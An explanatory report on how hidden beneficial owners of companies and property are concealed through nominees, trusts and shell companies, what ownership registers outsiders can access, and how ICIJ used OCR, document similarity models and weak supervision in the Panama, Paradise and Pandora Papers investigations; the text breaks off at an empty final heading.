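# Can machine learning help outsiders find the hidden owners of wealth and companies?

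## What is being hidden, and who is looking for it?

The beneficial owner of a company, house or bank account is the person who ultimately owns, controls or profits from it. The legal owner is the person or company named in the official record. They are usually the same person, but some people deliberately separate the two. Journalists, academics, campaign groups and investors have spent much of the past decade trying to trace the beneficial owners in these cases, using public registers, leaked files and, increasingly, machine learning. Machine learning is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

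In an invented case, Marta wants to buy a flat in London without her name being linked to it. She goes to a law firm in her home town, which writes to a company-formation agent in the British Virgin Islands. The agent creates Larch Ltd, a shell company, meaning one that has no real business and exists to hold assets or pass money. One of the agent's employees becomes Larch's director as a nominee, meaning he lends his name but makes no decisions. Larch's shares go into a trust, an arrangement in which one person hands assets to a trustee, who holds the title and manages them for the benefit of others, in this case Marta and her son. Larch then buys the flat with Marta's money.

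Anyone who looks up the flat finds Larch, its legal owner. Larch's legal owner is the trustee. Marta is the beneficial owner of the whole arrangement and appears in neither record. The law firm, the agent and the trustee are intermediaries, meaning firms that create and run such structures for clients.

Marta's difficulty is that the nominee is legally a director and could, in principle, sell the flat. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) quotes the usual remedy from journalists who worked on the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. At the start, the nominee signs a waiver of any claim against the owner, a power of attorney that lets the owner run the company, and an undated letter of resignation that lets the owner dismiss him retroactively at any time. Mossack Fonseca charged clients only $150 a year for a nominee director, and paid an employee, Leticia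 Montoya, $6,000 a year while she held that post in tens of thousands of companies.

There is still some risk that the nominee will keep the assets. After the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos died, the front men who held his embezzled money in Switzerland apparently took control of much of it. Nielson and Sharman describe a trade-off in which more secrecy means less control. This helps anyone searching for the owner, because every paper that secures Marta's control is also evidence of her ownership. She can do without the papers only if she trusts the nominee.

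### Control without ownership

Ownership is the easier half of the definition because it can be calculated. Under the European Union's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024), anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company, directly or through other companies, is a beneficial owner. To calculate an indirect holding, one multiplies the percentages along each chain of ownership and adds the results.

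*Unmasking Control*, a guide from the International Monetary Fund (Berkhout and Fernando, 2022), gives an example in which five shareholders each hold 20 per cent of Company A: Mr S, Ms R, and Companies B, C and D. Mr Q holds no shares in A directly, but he owns all of D, 80 per cent of C and 10 per cent of B, which gives him 38 per cent of A (20 + 16 + 2). He is the only person above the threshold. Ms R, who owns the rest of C, has 24 per cent (20 + 4).

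Ms R is Mr Q's daughter and holds her shares as his nominee, which would put 62 per cent of A under him. He also has a veto over decisions in B, of which he owns a tenth. Multiplying shareholdings would not have revealed either fact. The European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024) lists such routes to control, including a majority of the votes, the right to appoint or remove most of the board, a veto, an informal agreement and a family tie. A loan can also give control. Suppose Marta lends Larch the price of the flat, on terms that let her call in the debt at any time and forbid a sale without her consent. She then controls the flat without owning any shares, and her name appears only in the loan contract. Berkhout and Fernando warn that people can get around any ownership threshold in this way, however low a country sets it.

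### Who can demand an answer

Some of the people who might look for Marta can compel others to help. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects countries to give police and other authorities quick access to the names of companies' beneficial owners, and to share them with foreign counterparts. Berkhout and Fernando suggest that a company should have to answer within about 24 hours, and that officials should not have to give a reason, so that nobody tips off the owner. Tax offices can question the taxpayer and send requests abroad. They also receive data without asking, because countries send each other details of foreigners' financial accounts under the Common Reporting Standard, a system of automatic exchange of information.

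A bank has no search powers, but it can refuse a customer. A 2016 US rule requires banks to identify and verify the people behind a corporate customer, using a 25 per cent ownership test and a separate test of control (Butler 2026, *10 years after the Panama Papers*). To open an account for Larch, Marta or someone acting for her has to fill in a form naming these people, and could lie on it.

An outsider is someone who searches without legal power to compel disclosure, such as a journalist, researcher, campaign group or investor. Outsiders can ask Marta's lawyer who owns Larch, but the lawyer can refuse to answer. EBU Spotlight's *Tracing beneficial ownership with OSINT for financial crime*, a guide to open-source investigation for reporters, has a rule to stop at the login page and use only records that are public, openly licensed or legally obtained. Unlike officials, outsiders need no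 treaty to look at a foreign register and no suspicion of a crime to begin.

The insiders' powers also work less well in practice than on paper. By February 2022, according to Berkhout and Fernando, FATF's network had graded 120 countries and territories on how well they keep criminals from misusing companies and find out who owns them. None got the top grade, 11 got the second, 53 got moderate and 56 got low. The intermediaries, who know most, seldom volunteer information. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by FATF and the Egmont Group, the international network of financial intelligence units, drew on 106 case studies. In those cases, only four intermediaries had spotted and reported something suspicious. The analysts judged about half of the intermediaries complicit and the rest unwitting or negligent.

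Finding Marta would not show that she had done anything wrong. Nielson and Sharman think most uses of nominees and shell companies are legal and innocuous. When they set up companies in Australia and New Zealand, local law required a resident director, so a foreign owner there has to hire one whether or not she wants secrecy. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) built its *Offshore Leaks Database* from the Panama Papers and four other collections of leaked files. The database covers more than 810,000 offshore companies, trusts and funds, and carries a disclaimer that such entities have legitimate uses and that many people share the same or similar names. A match therefore doesn't establish that this is the right Marta or that she broke any law.

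Nominees appeared in a large majority of the cases in the FATF and Egmont Group study, but national authorities had supplied those cases as examples of concealment. The finding shows how common nominees are in such schemes, but not how many of the companies that use nominees have something criminal to hide.

### Four ways to hide a link

Searching for Marta means looking for a link between her and Larch. That link can be hidden in four ways. It can be unwritten, recorded only in someone's private files, falsified by putting another name in place of hers, or scattered across records that nobody has joined.

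If Marta had skipped the lawyers and put the flat in her brother-in-law's name by spoken agreement, no document would connect her to it. FATF and Egmont Group single out such informal nominees (spouses, children, other relatives, business associates) as a particular weakness. In a 2024 talk written up by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Karrie Kehoe of ICIJ told reporters that the director of a hundred companies could be a taxi driver in Azerbaijan, who may be paid a little or may have had no choice. Bearer shares had a similar effect because they belong to whoever physically holds the certificate, though many countries have now banned them. Evidence of an unwritten link can only be circumstantial. Berkhout and Fernando suggest asking whether the legal owner ever had the means to buy the asset or the experience to run it.

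Marta's power of attorney and undated letter are in the agent's files and the law firm's email, and outsiders will not see them unless someone leaks them. Even a leak may not be enough. ICIJ explains that ownership details are often in emails, power-of-attorney letters and internal notes, from which its staff cannot extract them systematically. It adds that Mossack Fonseca had often failed to collect the real owners' names at all, leaving that to banks and other go-betweens. Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, found that about 84,000 links in the public database mark a beneficial owner, fewer than five per cent of all the links between companies and the people or firms with a role in them. The others are mostly shareholders, directors and secretaries. Still, owners tell their agents a good deal. Kehoe's team confirmed that a Middle Eastern king secretly owned 14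 luxury homes in Britain and the United States when they found the royal palace listed as the client's home address in the agents' paperwork.

A register is right to list a nominee director, because he is the director. The link is false when a form asks for the beneficial owner and somebody writes in the nominee. Nielson and Sharman give the example of a Cypriot nominee who stood in for the real owner on Britain's register of beneficial owners, for a company connected to the 2020 Beirut explosion, which killed more than 200 people. Other false entries are cruder. The campaign group Global Witness found that a Russian director had apparently signed the papers for a British company three years after his death, and a corrupt Nigerian governor, James Ibori, listed his four-month-old child as a director. An outsider can sometimes catch entries like these by checking them against a death certificate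 or a date of birth, but a plausible stand-in who is a living adult is much harder to catch.

Scattered links are the most promising target for anyone with a computer. In the example of Mr Q, every holding could be on a public register, and the figure of 38 per cent would still be on none of them. People who sell secrecy know this. A provider in Hong Kong, where anyone can look up a company's shareholders, advised a customer to register a second company in the British Virgin Islands and make it the shareholder "in order to hide the ownership details". Joining the pieces is also hard because the spelling of names varies. Kehoe advises reporters to try Iain for Ian and Dunleary for Dún Laoghaire, and to expect the spelling of Russian names to change from one file to the next.

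Most real structures mix these methods. One country's records link Larch to the flat and another's link it to the trustee, while the letters that tie everything to Marta are in a filing cabinet.

### The work for machine learning

Investigators and researchers use machine learning for four main jobs. One is reading, which turns scans, emails and forms into tables of names, roles and dates. For the Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak from 14 offshore service providers, ICIJ combined machine learning with copying and pasting by hand, and each provider's files needed a different process. Reading makes a private link usable once someone has leaked the file that contains it. Another job is matching, or entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person or company. Investigators need it to find links scattered across records.

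Link prediction is more ambitious because it uses the known links in a network to estimate which unrecorded links exist. It is the only one of these jobs that aims directly at a connection no available document contains. Anomaly detection picks out cases that look unlike the rest, which gives an investigator a place to look but usually not a name. Villamil, Kertész and Wachs (2022), in *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption*, give the example of a complex public contract that officials advertise only three days before bids close, which may mean that an insider has tipped off a favoured firm. They add that no number of such red flags can prove corruption.

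Precision and recall measure how well these programs work. Suppose a leaked file lists 1,000 companies, of which 20 are Marta's. A program flags 50 companies, and 15 of those are hers. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flagged, is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. A more cautious setting might flag only five companies and get all five right, for a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 25 per cent. Which setting is better depends on how the results will be used. A reporter who plans to check every company by hand can accept a precision of 30 per cent, but anyone who published the list of 50 unchecked would wrongly attribute 35 companies to Marta.

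Outsiders can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flags, at least where the evidence exists. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires the total number of links, which nobody knows outside an invented example like Marta's 20 companies. Bingham notes that so much ownership information was never extracted from the documents behind the ICIJ data that a missing link does not show that someone is not the owner. Researchers who report recall are therefore usually measuring it on links that had already come to light. Recall may be a good deal lower for links that people hid more carefully.

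## What records can outsiders see?

An outsider who wanted to know who owns Marta's flat in London could start with the land register for England and Wales, which anyone can search online for a small fee. The entry would name Larch but not who is behind it. Governments built land registers to tax land, and later to assure buyers that the seller owned the house, so most registers record only who holds the legal title. They don't show who paid for a company-owned house or who lives in it rent-free.

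Knobel, Michel and colleagues (2026) examined 141 countries and territories in *Beneficial Ownership of Real Estate Around the World*, a study for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy. In 63, a central website gave the names of property owners, sometimes for a fee or only to residents or certain professions. Only seven gave the names free to everyone: Croatia, Denmark, Luxembourg, North Macedonia, Serbia, Slovenia and Sweden. The 63 exclude the UK because Scotland and Northern Ireland keep separate registers, so the total slightly understates what outsiders can find.

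The next step is the company registry, and what it holds depends heavily on where the company is registered. Companies House, the British registry, is among the most open. According to Indicator, a publication for online investigators, anyone can search it by company or by person and download the filed documents. These documents usually name the directors and shareholders. In Delaware, by contrast, the founding document of a limited liability company doesn't have to name any owner or manager.

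Companies House runs both a company registry and a separate ownership register, which is supposed to name the people at the end of each chain of ownership. The ownership register is only as accurate as what companies enter in it. It listed an Elizabeth Newman as the person in control of two cryptocurrency exchanges until reporters at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project found that somebody had invented her to hide a convicted embezzler. Companies House did not check identities then and has only recently begun to. Topograph, which sells company data, cites a finding by the non-profit Open Ownership that about 20 per cent of the entries name no individual owner, and that in about another 20 per cent the owners' shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

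In countries that make them public, court files list the parties to a dispute and sometimes contain bank statements or sworn evidence about who controls what. If Marta divorced, her husband's lawyers might well bring up Larch in court. But court files contain nothing about people who have never been to court, and many cases settle early or stay sealed.

Ships broadcast their name, identity number, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio signal meant to prevent collisions. The signal does not include the owner, and a crew can switch it off or send a false position. Trade statistics give the value of each type of goods that one country reports selling to another, but do not name buyers or sellers. Some countries also release individual customs records that name both, and data companies resell these records.

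Outsiders can read what owners told their own agents mainly in published leaks, such as ICIJ's database. These cover only the clients of firms whose files were leaked, and the information becomes increasingly out of date after the leak.

### The EU court ruling

The European Union went furthest in opening ownership registers. A 2015 directive required each member state to set one up for the authorities and banks. The public could use it if they showed a "legitimate interest", which the directive did not define. A 2018 amendment dropped that condition and opened the registers to everyone. In Luxembourg, a company and a beneficial owner each asked the register to hide their details. The register refused, and both sued. The local court referred the cases to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which struck down general public access throughout the Union on 22 November 2022.

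According to the press summary of the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (2022), the judges accepted that fighting money laundering can justify even a serious intrusion into private life, and that public registers help with it. They objected that an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances, and could keep and pass on what they found. The 2015 rules already gave access to outsiders with a legitimate interest, and the judges did not think that admitting everyone else would do enough extra good to justify the extra intrusion. The European Commission had pointed out that a legitimate interest is hard to define, but the judges answered that this was no reason to admit the whole public.

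The ruling's effect therefore depends on how much outsiders lose when they have to prove an interest first. Some privacy advocates think even this test gives too many people access. In a letter to EU officials, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asked whether a Twitter account, an academic post and some articles on the subject would entitle the letter's writer to ownership data on 31.5 million EU entities. A party in the Luxembourg case argued that publishing owners' wealth and addresses could lead to kidnapping.

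Campaigners for open registers reply that this fear is overblown. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) points out that the registers do not show what a person is worth or what a company owns, and that owners can usually give a work address. It mainly argues that companies operate in public and use systems the state provides, so who owns them is a public matter. It also says there is no evidence that disclosure has harmed anyone's privacy. Such harm would be hard to detect, though, because victims of burglary or fraud seldom learn how the criminals chose them. The Tax Justice Network's *Privacy Washing and Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (2024) describes the ruling as part of a long campaign by secrecy jurisdictions and the professionals who serve them, who also fought earlier reforms such as the automatic exchange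 of banking data.

The campaigners' best evidence is what people found while the registers were open. In 2018 Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. After the ruling, people who wanted to search another country's register, as the Czech branch had, often had trouble getting access.

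### Proving a legitimate interest

At least eight countries suspended public access straight after the ruling, shutting out journalists along with everyone else. The judges had said that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest, but each state decided how they should prove it. *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes how Transparency International tried in 2025 to get data from 14 countries that require such proof.

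Sweden let the group in at once with an electronic ID, and Belgium answered in under a week. France and Austria took about 20 days. Hungary refused after four months, asking for proof of close ties to the company, such as a business or family link. Germany had not replied to a request from March. Spain's electronic login did not work with any ID. Ireland refused because the group had not shown that the company had links to convicted people or assets in high-risk countries, though a reporter who could already show that would need the register much less.

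No country supplied historical data, such as the date someone became an owner. Without it, outsiders may not be able to tell that an owner who expected trouble transferred the shares to a cousin.

The EU's sixth directive on money laundering, from 2024, is supposed to fix most of this. Its *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (European Union, 2024) require states to presume that journalists, campaign groups and academics have a legitimate interest if their work concerns money laundering or the crimes that produce the money. They may see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the kind and size of the holding. They may also see past owners, including those of companies dissolved in the previous five years, and a description of the ownership structure.

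The European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024) requires registers to answer a first request within 12 working days from 10 November 2026, though they can extend this to 36 if there is a surge in requests. Approval lasts three years, and the other member states must accept it as proof of the applicant's occupation. Journalists and campaign groups no longer have to show a connection to the particular company they are looking up. Investors still have to show that they are likely to do business with the company, so they have little room to screen a whole market.

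The register may not alert the company that someone has looked, but an owner who makes a data protection request can generally find out who did. To protect journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering, the register gives the owner only their occupation, not their name. *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonian owners could learn this way that a journalist had checked their records. If only one newspaper is investigating, the owner may be able to work out who looked from the occupation alone.

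Member states had until 10 July 2026 to write the access rules into national law. On 25 September the Commission began proceedings against 18 of the 27 for not reporting that they had done so. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked all 18 again in late November. Austria had its new rules in force. Greece had passed a law but its access route was not yet running, and Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. He found no new step in eleven countries. Some of the 18, such as France and Luxembourg, still run some form of legitimate-interest access that they already had. *Beneficial Ownership Registers in the EU*, a guide from Kyckr, a company that sells registry data, counts 24 member states that allow such access in law, but says that in practice only 44 per cent of the registers admit journalists and researchers from outside the EU.

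The new EU rules will take away public access in a few countries. Anyone can still look up owners for free in Bulgaria's commercial register, but the government will end this by 17 December 2027 because of the rules, according to *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС* (Соколова and Николов, 2026).

### The American retreat

The United States never had a public ownership register. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. FinCEN reserved the information for the authorities and banks. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies.

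In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that a final rule made the exemption permanent from 14 August 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state must still report their owners, and they can leave out the American ones. FinCEN also said it would delete what Americans had already filed. According to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would lift a burden from millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security.

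Outsiders could never see this data, but they lost the chance that officials would use it to bring cases, whose court files outsiders could then read.

Tenant groups in New York backed a bill for a public, searchable database of the people behind limited liability companies, because many tenants could not find out who their landlord was. Medina (2026) reports in *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* that by the time the law took effect in January 2026, it no longer included the database or applied to most of the companies its supporters had wanted to expose.

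### The gaps in Britain's property register

Britain kept its main ownership register open after the EU ruling because it had concluded that publication was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it also opened the Register of Overseas Entities, which requires foreign companies that hold British property, such as Larch, to register and report their beneficial owners.

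In 2023 researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick, working with a data group, matched this register against land records for England and Wales. *Trusts and gaps in property ownership data* reports that foreign companies held about 152,000 properties, and that the public could not see the real owners of 109,000 of them. Even the police did not know the real owners of 54,000 of those, because the company was either missing from the register (15,000) or had left out essential information (39,000). The authorities could presumably identify the owners of the other 55,000 or so.

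The researchers attributed 87 per cent of the gaps to information that the government had chosen to leave outside the legislation, and only 6 to 9 per cent to rule-breaking. Trusts accounted for the largest share, 69,000 of the hidden properties. Companies House collected details of trusts but did not publish them. In Marta's case, Larch could have filed everything the law required, and a member of the public would still have found the trustee rather than Marta. Lord Agnew, who had resigned from the government over its record on corruption, proposed an amendment to close the gap, and the government opposed it. Since August 2025 people have been able to apply to Companies House for a trust's details, so the 2023 figures probably overstate today's gap.

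Companies that did file could also avoid naming anyone. Cowdock, a researcher at Transparency International's British branch, found that 2,358 companies on the register on 1 February 2023, 12 per cent of those that had filed, claimed to have no beneficial owner. Some of those claims may be true, because with five equal shareholders nobody reaches a 25 per cent threshold. More than 3,000 companies named another anonymous company as their owner, which in many cases broke the rules.

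Even with these gaps, Britain requires more disclosure than most countries. Most ownership laws apply to companies formed in the country itself, so a buyer can avoid them by using a foreign one. Knobel and colleagues found that 117 jurisdictions had ownership registration laws in February 2026. Only 40 of them required at least one kind of foreign company or trust to register its owners if it held local property, and six of those covered only trusts. The EU's 2024 package will extend the requirement to foreign companies that have bought property in the Union since 2014.

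Outsiders who cannot find Marta in London might try the British Virgin Islands, where Larch was formed. Outsiders used to find almost no ownership information in Britain's overseas territories. Gibraltar has let anyone search its register for free since February 2026; it previously charged £2.50. The British Virgin Islands gives access to people with a legitimate interest, as the EU does. O'Neal Webster's *Beneficial Ownership Information In The British Virgin Islands, Including Legitimate Interest Access* (2026) covers this system.

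### Why one lookup at a time is not enough

All of these searches start from a known flat or company. Somebody who wants to find everything Marta owns has to search by person instead. Estonia's register allows this, which can reveal that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner. Where a register lets people search only by company name, the only way to find all of Marta's companies is to open every entry. Reporters at the French newspaper Le Monde had this problem with Luxembourg's register, so they wrote a program to copy all of it and make it searchable by person.

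Machine learning needs bulk data, meaning a machine-readable copy of the whole register, for more than searching. If a matching program finds two Martas with the same surname and birth month, it needs data on how common the name is to estimate whether they are likely to be the same person. An anomaly detector needs records of thousands of ordinary companies to identify an unusual one. Link prediction needs data on the network around the missing link. A model trained only on companies that reporters had already looked up would mostly learn what makes reporters suspicious.

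Few outsiders could build such a copy by paying for single entries. Germany charged €1.65 an extract before tax when Transparency International tested it, the lowest fee the group found among the countries that charge. At that price, extracts for the 31.5 million entities in the Mishcon de Reya letter would cost about €52 million, and looking them up at one a minute, day and night, would take 60 years. Finland offers general access under a contract that costs €200, which shows that the price of single extracts is a policy choice.

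The EU's judges have now objected specifically to bulk access. Latvia had published the names, contact addresses and holdings of every shareholder in its public limited companies, for anyone to download. Seventeen minority shareholders complained. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), delivered on 3 September, the judges held that EU data protection law forbids putting such data online without conditions. They objected partly because users could download it all at once without identifying themselves. They worried that people could use it to build a profile of a shareholder's wealth and of the sectors and firms he or she invests in. An outsider's program tries to build much the same profile, so its purpose conflicts with the court's concern.

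The EU's new access rules provide for electronic access for journalists and campaign groups but do not mention copies of the whole register. They should still make the data easier to combine. Open Ownership's *European Union takes important steps towards standardised and interoperable beneficial ownership information* welcomes the plan for a uniform format across the member states, but says it is not yet clear whether users will see a chain of companies running through several countries as a whole or have to piece it together themselves. *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports* (Boffa, 2026) says the format will not apply to older entries at first.

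Anyone with enough money can buy bulk data instead. Moody's says that its Orbis database, which draws on more than official registers, has grown from 28.7 million to 32.0 million ownership links in Western Europe since the 2022 ruling. These figures come from the seller, but they suggest that the ruling changed who can run a large search more than it changed how much data exists. Outsiders who can't afford such data mostly rely on the British register, which anyone can download in full, and on the leaks that ICIJ has published.

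## What did machine learning add to the offshore leak investigations?

Much of what outsiders know about the owners of offshore companies comes from leaks that ICIJ has investigated with newspapers and broadcasters. The Panama Papers of 2016 contained 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca. The Paradise Papers of 2017 contained more than 13 million files from the law firm Appleby, the trust company Asiaciti and 19 government company registries. The Pandora Papers of 2021 contained 11.9 million files from 14 providers. Díaz-Struck, Schilis-Gallego and Romera calculate in *Infrastructuring Collaborations Around the Panama and Paradise Papers* that spending one minute on each file in the Paradise Papers would take a reporter 26 years.

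According to ICIJ's descriptions of its methods, machine learning played only a small part in the Panama Papers and a larger one in later investigations, where it mainly sorted documents.

Before any of that, reporters have to check that a leak is genuine. According to The Namibian's *The story that rocked the world*, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung received the Panama files in 2015. One of its reporters and ICIJ's director already had about a million Mossack Fonseca documents from an earlier source, and they and their colleagues spent hours comparing the two sets by hand to make sure they matched.

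### From scans to a search box

Many of the Panama files were images of pages, such as scanned contracts, which had to be converted to text before a computer could search them. Optical character recognition (OCR) software does this by comparing the shapes on the page with letters it has learned to recognise. In OpenNews' *The People and Tech Behind the Panama Papers*, Mar Cabra, who then ran ICIJ's data unit, describes running OCR on 30 to 40 rented servers in parallel. ICIJ then built an index, which lists the words in the files and where each one occurs. About 99 per cent of the data went through both steps.

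OCR is an old form of machine learning, and it was probably the most useful one in the project because it made scanned letters searchable. But OCR makes mistakes, so although ICIJ processed 99 per cent of the data, the share of words read correctly may have been lower.

After that, reporters searched the files by keyword and read the results. Anuška Delić, a Slovenian reporter, started with "Slovenia" and got about 4,000 results, few enough to look at every one. Reporters could also upload a list, such as all the politicians in their country, and get back the names that appeared in the files. The search could match a name even if its order was reversed or it had an extra word in the middle.

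The links between people and companies came from Mossack Fonseca's own client database. It did not arrive in its original form, so two ICIJ programmers rebuilt it, using codes in the documents to match records that belonged together. They put it into a graph database, which stores people and companies as points and the relationships between them as lines. A reporter could click on a person and see the companies linked to them. Partners could see there that Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur Gunnlaugsson, had been a shareholder of a British Virgin Islands company called Wintris.

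The graph showed a link that the law firm had recorded, but a person still had to find out what it meant. ICIJ brought in an Icelandic journalist, Johannes Kristjansson, who went through thousands of bankruptcy records, as well as parliamentary and company records. ICIJ's *Cracking the veil of secrecy* reports that Gunnlaugsson did not declare his half of Wintris when he entered parliament in 2009 and sold it to his wife later that year for one dollar.

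Marina Walker Guevara, then ICIJ's deputy director, called the search of the Panama Papers "highly manual and time-consuming" in ICIJ's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Crack More Panama Papers Stories*. Reporters could search only for what they already knew, and she often wondered what stories they had missed. Three reporters at the Indian Express nearly missed one. They had worked on the files for eight months when, a few days before publication, a colleague in Pakistan posted the name of the Indian actress Aishwarya Rai on the project's message board. A record that had been in the database all along listed her as a director of a company in the British Virgin Islands. Her media adviser called the information "totally untrue and false".

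### Finding documents nobody had searched for

Keyword searches can also return too many results, and some phrases returned 150,000 in the Paradise Papers. ICIJ's *How machine learning is revolutionizing journalism* (2018) describes how the data team tried to reduce that number. A program removed common words such as "the", reduced the others to their roots, and grouped documents that shared many of the remaining words. One group might consist of loan agreements and another of directors' resignations. The team then used documents it had already sorted to train a model that put new ones into categories.

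The categories included nominee agreements, powers of attorney and registers of members. These papers let an owner like Marta keep control of Larch, so they are a good place to look for owners. But ICIJ had applied the method only to files that contained certain keywords, so it would have missed a nominee agreement that had none of those words or in which OCR had garbled them.

For the Mauritius Leaks of 2019, more than 200,000 files from a law firm on the island, reporters had a way to search without keywords. Quartz, a business news site, built a model for ICIJ that takes a document and finds others like it. The model uses doc2vec, a method that learns from the files, without any labels, to turn each document into a list of numbers. Documents with similar wording get similar numbers, so the program looks for the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the one it was given.

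The reporters were looking for a particular kind of tax return, but ordinary search missed some because OCR had turned "CTX Return" into "C'I'X Return". To test the model, its builder used it to rank documents by similarity to one return, then checked where 14 other known returns ranked. He had found these 14 by searching for a standard phrase, so he first deleted that phrase from them. Eleven were in the top 26 and all 14 in the top 53. Many of the other documents near the top were tax returns he had not seen before.

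This is good evidence that the model could find returns without the phrase, but weaker evidence that it could find returns that differed in other ways, because all 14 had come from the same keyword search. The builder acknowledged he could not say how many the model had missed.

Some documents were also hard to find because they were inside others. A company's accounts might take up three pages of a 160-page file whose other pages are about opening a bank account. Quartz cut every file into overlapping slices of 1,000 words and treated each slice as a document. Quartz found one set of accounts this way on page 35 of a contract between two investment companies. Will Fitzgibbon, ICIJ's lead reporter on the project, said he had not seen some of the accounts the model found, largely because they were so deep in bundled files.

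The Luanda Leaks of 2020 were more than 700,000 files about the Angolan businesswoman Isabel dos Santos. Quartz's *AI for investigations* describes the software Quartz used to search them, which turns each sentence into 512 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if one is in English and the other in Portuguese. Reporters who wanted to know which companies dos Santos was involved with gave the program the minutes of a few board meetings. It returned other board papers that a search for "minutes" would have missed, including a letter authorising someone to vote by proxy.

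### Rules written by reporters

Sorting documents into exact categories usually requires hand-labelled examples, often thousands of them. Few newsrooms have time to do the labelling, and they cannot send secret files to outside workers. In 2019 ICIJ began working with a Stanford University laboratory on weak supervision, a method that avoids most of the labelling.

Reporters write rules instead of labeling the documents themselves. To find nominee agreements, for example, one rule might mark any document that contains both "nominee" and "indemnify" as a match, and another might mark anything that looks like a newspaper article as not a match. Each rule is often wrong and gives no answer on many documents. The laboratory's software, Snorkel, estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, then combines their answers into a probable label for each document. A model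 trained on these labels can pick up signs that none of the rules include.

The partners first tried this on a public database of reports on faulty medical devices rather than on offshore files, partly because the database suited research the laboratory was already doing. The US Food and Drug Administration would not say whether the injured patients were men or women, but the reports often included words such as "she" or "male patient". ICIJ's *We Used AI to Identify the Sex of 340,000 People* describes how three journalists labelled 1,000 reports as female, male or unknown, for use in developing and testing the system. A data analyst and a student then wrote rules based on pronouns, adjectives and body organs.

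When journalists checked the results, they found mistakes that the programmers had not expected. The program confused patients with nurses and spouses in the same report. It also treated "a crack was identified on the female connector" as a reference to a woman. The team added rules for the nurses and spouses and ran the system on ten years of reports. After about six months' work, they had identified the patient's sex in 23 per cent of the injury and death cases, with 96 per cent accuracy.

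At 96 per cent accuracy, about 13,600 of the 340,000 patients had the wrong label. That matters little for an overall percentage, but it would matter a great deal if each label were a public statement that a named person owned a company. The other 77 per cent of cases remained unknown, mostly because the reports contained no pronoun or adjective for the software to use.

### Fourteen providers, fourteen ways of filing

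The Pandora Papers were harder to organise than the Panama Papers because each of the 14 providers kept its records differently. Some filed by client, some by office, and some had no apparent system. ICIJ's *Pandora Papers* says that only 4 per cent of the files were structured, with their data already in tables. The rest included more than four million PDFs, some over 10,000 pages long.

Uploading the files and making them searchable took about two weeks, according to *Pandora Papers*, slides by ICIJ's technology chief (Romera, 2021). Reporters searched the files in Datashare, a free program that ICIJ had begun developing around the time of the Panama Papers. Datashare picks out the names of people, organisations and places in them and lets reporters search everything in one place. Structuring, researching and analysing the records took ICIJ more than a year in all.

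ICIJ used machine learning to find the forms it wanted inside longer documents and separate them from the surrounding pages. It did this with scikit-learn, a free collection of standard machine-learning methods, and Fonduer, a tool from the same Stanford laboratory for documents whose meaning depends on their layout. Where a provider had recorded owners in spreadsheets, ICIJ removed duplicates and merged the spreadsheets. Staff wrote ordinary programs to copy the fields from PDFs with a regular layout, and typed in handwritten forms themselves.

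ICIJ also trained a model to tag background-check material so that reporters could leave it out of their searches. Providers are supposed to check their clients, so their folders contain news articles, Wikipedia pages and extracts from commercial databases of risky people. A search for a president's name would return many of these even if the president had never been a client. Reporters who excluded the tagged files would miss any real client document the model had tagged by mistake. ICIJ gives no error rate for this model or for the one that found the forms.

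The result was a list of more than 29,000 beneficial owners of 27,000 companies, from 11 of the 14 providers. That was more than twice as many owners as in the Panama Papers. Software does not deserve most of the credit, because a significant proportion of the owners in the Pandora Papers came from reports required by law. After the Panama Papers, the British Virgin Islands passed a law in 2017 that required providers to report the real owners of companies to the authorities. The public could not see these reports, but the providers had copies, which were included in the leak.

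ICIJ compared the names with sanctions lists, earlier leaks, and lists of billionaires and political leaders. Reporters found some false matches by checking public records and passports, and discarded them. More than 330 politicians and senior officials remained after two rounds of fact-checking. Staff gathered the details for the section on American trusts by hand. An ICIJ journalist interviewed in *Inside the Pandora Papers* said the method was almost the same as for the Panama Papers.

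### The passport detector

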